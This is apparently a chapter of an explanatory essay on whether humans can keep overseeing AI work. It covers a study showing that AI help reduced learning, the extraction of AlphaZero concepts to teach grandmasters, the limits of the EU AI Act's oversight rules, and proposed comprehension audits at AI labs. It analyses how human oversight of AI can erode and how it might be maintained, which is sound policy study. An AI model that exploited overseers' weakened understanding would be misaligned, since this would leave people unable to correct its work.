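Extra time doesn't help a reviewer who can't recognise a mistake. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help keeps people from learning to recognise mistakes. They recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who used the programming language Python every week. None knew Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that handle several tasks at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, and one randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

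The engineers who had the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and the others 67 per cent. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill an overseer needs most. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the assistant saved only about two minutes on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it.

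The researchers watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted those with the assistant by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
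| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as the engineers who had no assistant. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it doesn't measure what anyone would remember a month later.

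*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that randomised experiments in this area are small and mostly test people who are still learning. Shen and Tamkin's result is therefore good evidence that people can finish a task with AI without learning how it works, but much weaker evidence that experts lose skills they already have.

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this now applies to people who oversee AI agents, and cite studies that link heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. They also warn of a feedback loop, since developers may train later models on the judgments of overseers whose skills have declined.

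This matters even to people who don't review work for a living. The bakery owner can pay a tax lawyer to check a model's plan only if lawyers still learn to write such plans. If junior lawyers let a model draft everything, few senior lawyers may be able to find its mistakes in fifteen years. The best human experts would then be less skilled than today's, and a model could surpass them without improving.

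Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers build pauses into their products and help overseers catch up when they lose track of what an agent is doing. Employers could rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue, and have them keep practising the work itself. All of these measures take some of the time that AI saves.

### Teaching people what a program has learned

People can also learn from a system that is better than they are. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new chess ideas inside AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, and tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

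AlphaZero examines many continuations before it moves. The researchers took a line of play that it preferred and several that it rejected, and recorded the activity in one layer of its network after each move. That activity is a long list of numbers, z. They then looked for a list of weights, v, such that at every step

v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

The product v · z is a score, the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. The weights therefore pick out something the preferred line has more of, such as active pieces. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They favoured weights that were mostly zero, which keeps the concept simple. To find concepts AlphaZero had learned late, they used only positions where two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

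This produced many candidate concepts. To find those useful for teaching, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, together with the full version's choice of moves. They tested it on new positions involving the same concept and compared the result with that of training on random positions. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

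A second test eliminated concepts that human players probably already had. The researchers collected 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and extracted the main patterns of network activity from each set. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than those from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. At those rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

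Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and took a second test. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves than before. In one example position, AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the side of the board away from the fighting, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. Most players would capture a pawn or piece on the side where the fighting is. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated such plans.

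Four players who improve after training can show that such learning is possible, but they can't show how common it is or how much of the gain came from the concepts. Some of it may have come from practice with the puzzles, or from learning to expect odd moves. The researchers had also selected the concepts for being teachable, so the result says little about the rest of what AlphaZero knows. (A concept could fail the first test because it was useless, so the discarded ones aren't necessarily beyond human understanding.)

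The grandmasters also had to work out each idea from examples, since AlphaZero can't explain itself in words. Schut and colleagues chose them because they are exceptionally good at this. A casual player shown the same queen move would probably learn only the move, not the idea behind it.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a superhuman Go program to assess more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. The quality of human moves improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared, and players more often tried moves that nobody had played before. The timing suggests that they learned from AI, though other changes in the game may have contributed. Players may also make better moves without understanding them, since they can memorise a program's openings.

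Go and chess players have had years to study these programs, and can test an idea by playing it. Overseers rarely have either advantage. An ordinary approval process doesn't require a busy reviewer to study a change until she understands it, so some people propose adding that requirement.

### Setting a minimum

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. Mitchell and colleagues list other things the Act expects overseers to be able to do, including notice anomalies, interpret the output, resist relying on it too much, and override it.

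The Act doesn't specify how much understanding is enough, as Bodkin and colleagues point out. It also concerns the system more than each piece of work. An overseer may know that a model often gets tax deadlines wrong and still be unable to tell whether a particular deadline is right. But knowing the model's weaknesses helps her decide when to pay for an expert.

Many uses of AI will fall outside the rule. A system counts as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or serves one of eight listed purposes, such as education or the administration of justice (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). An assistant that advises a bakery owner on tax probably wouldn't qualify. The high-risk duties also won't start until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. *Regulating AI Agents*, the same paper, adds that the Act's approach to oversight suits AI agents badly, because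 people deploy agents so that they can work with little supervision.

Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a more direct standard called the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. As Bodkin and colleagues describe it, oversight becomes empty when people's understanding falls below this level. Organisations would test people periodically without AI help and take corrective action if anyone fell short. This addresses a weakness of Article 14, which is that an organisation can meet a design requirement while its staff understand very little. But the proposal doesn't cover how to apply the threshold at a leading AI company, or what would have to stop when somebody failed.

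### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to fill that gap. They have in mind companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. Independent experts would work inside the company for months and examine contributions such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. They would choose some contributions for their importance, some at random, and some because of warning signs, such as a sudden rise in output with fewer review comments.

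The auditors would first study the contribution without telling the people responsible, then call them to a meeting at short notice so that they couldn't cram. The meeting would resemble the oral examination of a doctoral thesis and last perhaps ninety minutes. Contributors could use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions, because the audit would test whether they understood the work when they approved it.

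| Required understanding | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep | the design, what the code does, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Good familiarity | the main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | what happens inside an AI model and why it behaves as it does |

Nobody fully understands how these models work, so for the last row, contributors would only have to know as much as others in the field.

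If a team failed, the company would have to pause every release that depended on the contribution until the team showed that it understood the work. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Individuals wouldn't face punishment, since fear would encourage them to hide what they didn't know.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented team whose software tests versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens if a test run stops early, he says the software leaves that run out of the ranking. A colleague then opens the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A version that crashed could therefore outrank one that finished, and nobody present knows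 whether this has ever happened. The team fails the audit, although colleagues had reviewed every change and all the automatic tests had passed.

In another invented case, an engineer can't explain an odd result and gives a poor reason for ignoring it. She passes the audit because she knows exactly what she did and sees the flaw when the auditor points it out. The audit tests whether people understand their work, not whether the work is good.

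### What audits would cost and what they would miss

Nobody has yet reported trying these audits. Bodkin and colleagues list the lack of real-world experience as a limitation and propose a three-month pilot with 22 audits. They estimate the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. It wouldn't force the company to pause anything.

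If the pilot found no gaps, that could mean the staff understood their work well or the audits were bad at detecting ignorance. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot couldn't distinguish the two. One remedy would be to slip in a few people who had only read a summary of the contribution and never worked on it. If the auditors passed them, that would show the audits were bad at detecting ignorance.

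For a leading AI company, delays and the extra work needed to pass an audit would be far more expensive than a few hours of meetings. A team that has to understand everything it approves can work only as fast as people can read and think, and its competitors may not accept that limit. Bodkin and colleagues therefore think governments may eventually have to require the audits. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access could also be reluctant to fail it.

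Random audits can detect a widespread problem but will usually miss a rare one. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, that chance falls to 58 per cent, and it would take 90 audits to reach 99 per cent. To find rarer failures, the auditors would have to rely on warning signs.

Many contributions are too large for one person to know completely. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore pass a team if at least one member could answer for each important part. That is reasonable, but it could miss errors that arise between specialists, as when the bakery owner's two lawyers read the date of sale differently. Questions about how the parts fit together might expose such errors, if the auditors thought to ask them. When an expert leaves a team, those who continue important work would, under the proposal,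 have about two months to learn what she knew.

Audits are least useful where no human can understand the work. Suppose a model invents a way of training other models that works well in every test, but the method relies on an idea nobody can follow. The team would fail the audit, and further study might not help. The company would have to give up the method or lower the standard, much like the overseers in Christiano's particle accelerator example. The auditors couldn't settle the matter, because they would have to understand the method to judge anyone's explanation of it.

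Giving up the method would be unnecessary if there were another reliable way to check it. Alpöge would probably fail an audit of his own proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but Lean has checked every step. No program can check a new training method this way, and tests can miss a fault that appears only after release. After a failed audit, the company would at least know that it had approved the method on the tests alone.
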